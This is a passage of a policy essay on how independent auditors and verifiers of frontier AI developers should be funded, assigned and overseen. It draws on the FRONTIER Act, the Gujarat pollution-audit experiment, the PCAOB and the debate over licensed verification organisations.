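The bill in Congress is unusually thorough on models that a developer uses only in its own work, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model internally. The developer must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. An IVO's duties also cover internal use, and the Secretary can stop such use by emergency order.

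California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers make these assessments themselves, and the law doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check them against the models in use.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the European market, and the Act excludes research and development before that point. Its introductory text says that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a product, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exception covers a research model that only writes code for its successor. The Commission would then have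 to establish how the model was being used before it could rely on its power to test the model.

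## Who should pay for and oversee the assurance bodies?

In most industries a company chooses and pays its own auditors, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to soften bad news. AI developers also give examiners access to private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side", one interviewee told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same dependence. Paying examiners from another source would therefore still leave them dependent on developers for access.

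### Five sources of money

Having the examined company pay is the quickest arrangement to set up, and Anthropic chose it for Accenture, whose AI business supplies some of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose much more than one evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

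Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Anthropic seems to accept that who pays assessors matters, since it said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Under a levy, a public body collects a charge from every developer and hires the examiners itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. For AI, the sums would be small. A developer just reaching the FRONTIER Act's top revenue threshold would average about $1.7 billion in revenue a year, so a 0.1% levy would raise about $1.7 million. That would be enough for an audit at the second AI Assurance Level if the low end of Brundage and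 colleagues' estimate is right.

A levy can still create dependence if a few companies pay most of it and can take their fees elsewhere. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and Washington Mutual supplied roughly an eighth of its income. The Office knew of serious weaknesses in Washington Mutual's lending for years but did little before the bank failed in 2008. If six AI developers shared a levy, each would pay a sixth on average, which is more than Washington Mutual's share. The law should therefore set the amount and prevent companies from choosing to pay a different body instead.

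Taxes pay for inspectors general and the National Transportation Safety Board, so politicians can withhold their funding but companies can't. The draft law that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for CAISI, the US government's testing centre, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

Insurers have an unusual motive to be strict, because they pay if an inspector misses a fault. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV, an independent inspection system that now covers cars and medical devices. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay, and an insurer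 has little reason to look for harm that its policies exclude.

Philanthropists already support METR and several other evaluators. They can act before any law exists, and they can stop whenever their interests change.

The table gives rough judgements about how each source would suit the three kinds of work.

| Source | Who can withhold the money | Audits | Inspections | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
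| **Examined company** | The company | Tolerable for routine compliance, weak for adequacy | Weak, since the client can decline repeat visits | Unsuitable |
| **Levy** | Legislators, perhaps after lobbying by the payers | Best fit, if a public body also picks the auditor | Best fit | Good for permanent staff, but a large inquiry may exceed the budget |
| **Taxation** | Legislators and the executive | Good, though slow to expand | Good | Best fit, with a reserve for large cases |
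| **Insurers** | The insurer | A useful extra check | Good for the risks they cover | Unsuitable, since the finding may decide who pays |
| **Philanthropy** | Donors | Good for trying out methods | Good for developing tests | Useful for a second opinion |

Audits and inspections follow a plan, so a regulator can estimate their cost and set a levy to match. The cost of investigations is harder to predict because it depends on which accidents happen. An investigator with a fixed budget might have to drop one inquiry to start another, and one who had to ask the developer for more money would give the developer a say in how far the inquiry went. A reserve approved in advance avoids both problems. The government could later charge the developer for the inquiry, provided the charge did not depend on the findings.

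### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, whose inspections they also studied in a parallel experiment. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions in three seasons of the year and sent the results to the regulator.

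The scheme already had safeguards of the kind now proposed for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the measurements for a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

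The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
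- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old rules to measure how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors at these plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their figures for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, were especially suspicious. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the backchecks put only 19% there. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did.

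Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, but some cheating continued. For suspended particles, auditors still reported readings just below the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme. Better firms joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the result. The new rules made the same firms more truthful than they were under the old rules, which left them free to please their clients.

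The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which allows comparison across pollutants.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

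Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was above the limit but less than one and a half times it. Plants cut their pollution when a truthful report was likely to lead to a penalty. Truthful audits of AI developers would probably have a similarly uneven effect if the regulator acted only on extreme findings.

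The researchers tentatively put the cost of the scheme at $1,300 a plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Why nobody can credit one part of the reform

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together. To measure the effect of each change, the researchers would have needed separate groups of plants, such as one with only random assignment and another with only central payment, and 473 plants were too few to divide that way.

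They also had reason to doubt that the parts would work on their own. An auditor paid by a central fund but still chosen by the plant has the same motive to please the plant. Without backchecks, an auditor can pocket higher pay or share it with the client. If auditors are backchecked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency is still valuable to them. If they are randomly assigned but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to take the samples. If the parts depend on one another in this way, adding up their separate effects would not give the effect of the package.

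The accuracy bonus began only in the second year. Until then, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new scheme had been falling gradually as the plants got cleaner. When the bonus started in January, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not choose at random who got it and when, so something else that changed that month could be responsible.

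The Gujarat results would therefore not be evidence for a policy that copied only the cheapest part, such as central payment. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

The method would need changes for AI. A second team can measure a chimney again ten days later, but a developer may have altered its model by then, so the auditors would have to keep a fixed copy and a record of its settings. Two teams can repeat a hacking test and compare scores, but comparing their judgements about whether a safety framework is adequate would not show which team was right, because there is no independent measurement to check them against. A bonus for accuracy would suit compliance checks and model tests, but elsewhere it could do harm by rewarding auditors who guess what the second team will think.

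Random assignment also has a drawback when the client is complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of such clients might need assignments longer than a year, because they have to learn each client's books. An AI auditor has to learn a developer's code and internal tools as well. A public body could choose a team at random from a short list of qualified ones and keep that team in place for perhaps three years.

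### The board that inspects financial auditors

After the fraud at Enron, Congress decided that American accountants should no longer police themselves. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers the auditors of listed companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, however, so the main conflict of interest remains. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

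The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mainly ones they think risky, and read the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They do not audit the client again, so they may fault an audit that reached the right opinion or pass one that missed a well-hidden fraud.

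In 2024 the inspectors found that 39% of the audits they reviewed lacked sufficient evidence, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These rates are probably higher than the rate for all audits, because inspectors choose audits where they expect problems. They are still high for a profession with detailed standards and more than two decades of outside inspection. AI auditing has neither, so a regulator should expect many early audits to be poor and should budget for identifying them.

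The board publishes such deficiencies, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors can't tell which firms had problems. An AI equivalent could publish each criticism with the date the firm fixed the problem.

The PCAOB's legal position is weaker than its powers suggest. The SEC approves its budget and appoints its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but struck down the rule that protected members from dismissal without good cause. The SEC can now remove them at will, and in 2025 its new chairman asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign. That year the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision broke the Senate's budget rules. As with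 the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025, the board's leaders have little protection, though its staff and standards can outlast them.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the official who licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) order repeats of their assessments, much like backchecks. But the bill leaves those repeats to the official's discretion, so an IVO with friends in the department might never face one. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that strangers would repeat one reading in five, whoever was in charge.

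California has started more modestly. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that creates a state framework for IVOs and another that creates a register of AI auditors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). SB 813 and AB 1405 had pursued the same aims the year before. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both new laws. A register helps the public identify the auditors, but someone still has to repeat their work to check whether they were right.

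*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) proposes a permanent board to set audit standards for AI and keep revising the methods. It argues that a fixed standard would soon be out of date, and that competing standards would let companies pick whichever suited them. Evaluators have begun to organise themselves, and NPR mentions an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, chaired by Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce. Such a group knows the science best, but American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until 2002, when Congress took that job away for listed companies because it no longer trusted them with it. An AI board could draw on evaluators' knowledge while giving most of the votes to people who neither sell nor buy audits.

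### Scholl's argument against competing verifiers

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at the RAND graduate school, criticises the IVO model that Fathom promotes. He argues that licensing verifiers will not fix a market in which developers choose their own verifier.

Scholl mainly compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies. Before 2008, banks packaged loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top AAA rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business at once, while any penalty for leniency would come years later and be too small to threaten the firm. He concludes that the agencies followed their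 incentives, and that IVOs would likewise do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost.

Research on ratings supports him. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

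Scholl also doubts that the penalties would be harsh enough. He notes that accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Enron's auditor lost its clients, but governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few remain. He expects that some buyers of AI, too, would prefer a lenient verifier, since people outside the transaction would bear much of the harm. A property owner, by contrast, wants a strict fire inspector because the owner's own building might burn down.

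### The reply from supporters of licensed verifiers

Fathom answers that no legislature can specify testing methods in advance and that competition will improve them. It says verifiers will be "accountable for real-world outcomes" because the government can revoke their licences if their work proves inadequate. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, shares some of Scholl's worry. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the large laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, so it has a stake in the bill's success, although it takes no corporate donations.

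King adds to the defence by arguing that each verifier would build up a reputation and would risk its licence by doing biased or shoddy work. But he also writes that no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Scholl expects verifiers to compete on two of these qualities, speed and price. A developer may well avoid an incompetent verifier, but it has much less reason to avoid one that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied.

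In some respects, the bill is stronger than the scheme Scholl attacked. He describes a system that developers may opt into in return for some protection from lawsuits, whereas the bill would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers and send the results straight to the government. But a developer would still choose its IVO and could choose a different one next time.

The threat of losing a licence will deter lenient reports only if they are discovered often enough. Suppose an IVO can earn $3 million by keeping a client that would leave after a harsh report, and that its licence is worth $30 million in future profits. If only a visible disaster can expose leniency, and the chance of one is 5%, the expected loss from leniency is $1.5 million, which is less than the IVO gains. If a public body also repeats a random fifth of all assessments and detects half of the lenient ones it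 repeats, the chance of exposure rises to 14.5%. The expected loss rises to about $4.4 million, which is more than the IVO gains, even though the penalty is the same.

These numbers are invented, and the second result assumes that officials would revoke the licence. With only three IVOs in the market, officials would hesitate, because the clients of the one losing its licence would have to find another at once, and the other two might lack the staff to take them on. Regulators need smaller penalties that they are willing to use, such as fines, a ban on new clients or the repayment of a fee. Scholl points out that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's earlier version of the idea would have let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers, a power that Fathom's version leaves out. An IVO that can punish a client only by refusing certification loses income by doing so.

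Scholl also rejects random assignment, the obvious remedy, because he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive better testing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that he dismisses it too soon. Auditors there could not compete for clients, but in the second year they competed on accuracy, and the best earned 50% more than the worst for the same audit. A public body could similarly send more work to the IVOs whose findings were confirmed by a repeat check. Verifiers would still compete, but developers would no longer choose the winner. This would suit model tests better than judgements of adequacy.

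### How much evaluators can do now

There are too few AI auditors today for any country to assign them by lottery. METR has fewer than 50 staff, while Stein and colleagues thought a single public body would need hundreds.

Money is becoming less of an obstacle. According to CNBC, METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Donors may fulfil those commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the growth is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

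Private investors have also begun to fund testing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million of new funding in August. But Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field as a whole was "not robust enough right now".

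METR goes further than most to keep its income separate from AI companies. It takes no funding from them and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR was not paid for its inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face breach, in line with its general rule against accepting compensation for such work.

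It does accept free use of the companies' models, as it did in that inquiry, and describes the amount as significant. Access matters more than the money. METR's *Featured Research* lists six pieces of work with companies between October 2025 and August 2026, four of them on Anthropic's risk reports or monitoring. Although Anthropic didn't pay for that work, it could have ended it by declining to cooperate. A levy could pay for computing time at the ordinary price, but only a legal right of access would stop a developer from punishing an unwelcome report by withdrawing access.

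Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need independence "financially and otherwise", and asked whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Donor funding partly protects METR from that risk. A firm such as Vals AI has investors who expect a return, and developers are among the obvious customers for tests of their models.

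### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked at a frontier developer or could get a job at one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage of AVERI. Others move from evaluators to developers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, had earlier worked at Apollo Research.

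Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees often hold shares in a developer that they cannot sell for some time, so their savings may depend on the company they are examining. They also warn that evaluators who hope for a job at a developer may hesitate to offend it. Shares can also bias evaluators against a developer's rivals. Someone who owns part of OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic, so removing that person only from OpenAI's cases would not be enough.

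A few staff moves from the PCAOB to the accounting firm KPMG compromised the board's inspections. KPMG used these hires and a contact still at the board to learn which of its audits the inspectors were about to examine, and partners then reviewed the working papers for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in training exams. Random backchecks don't work if the auditor knows which readings the inspectors will repeat, so an AI oversight body would have to make its selections as late as possible and share them with very few people.

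Long bans on changing jobs would be a mistake while so few people can do the work. Under a narrower rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit at the firm within the past year. AI assurance bodies could adopt the same one-year gap for anyone who led an examination. They could let junior staff move freely but keep them off cases that involve a recent or prospective employer. They should also publish their examiners' shareholdings in AI companies, and keep anyone with a large holding in a company off reports on that company or its rivals until they have sold it.
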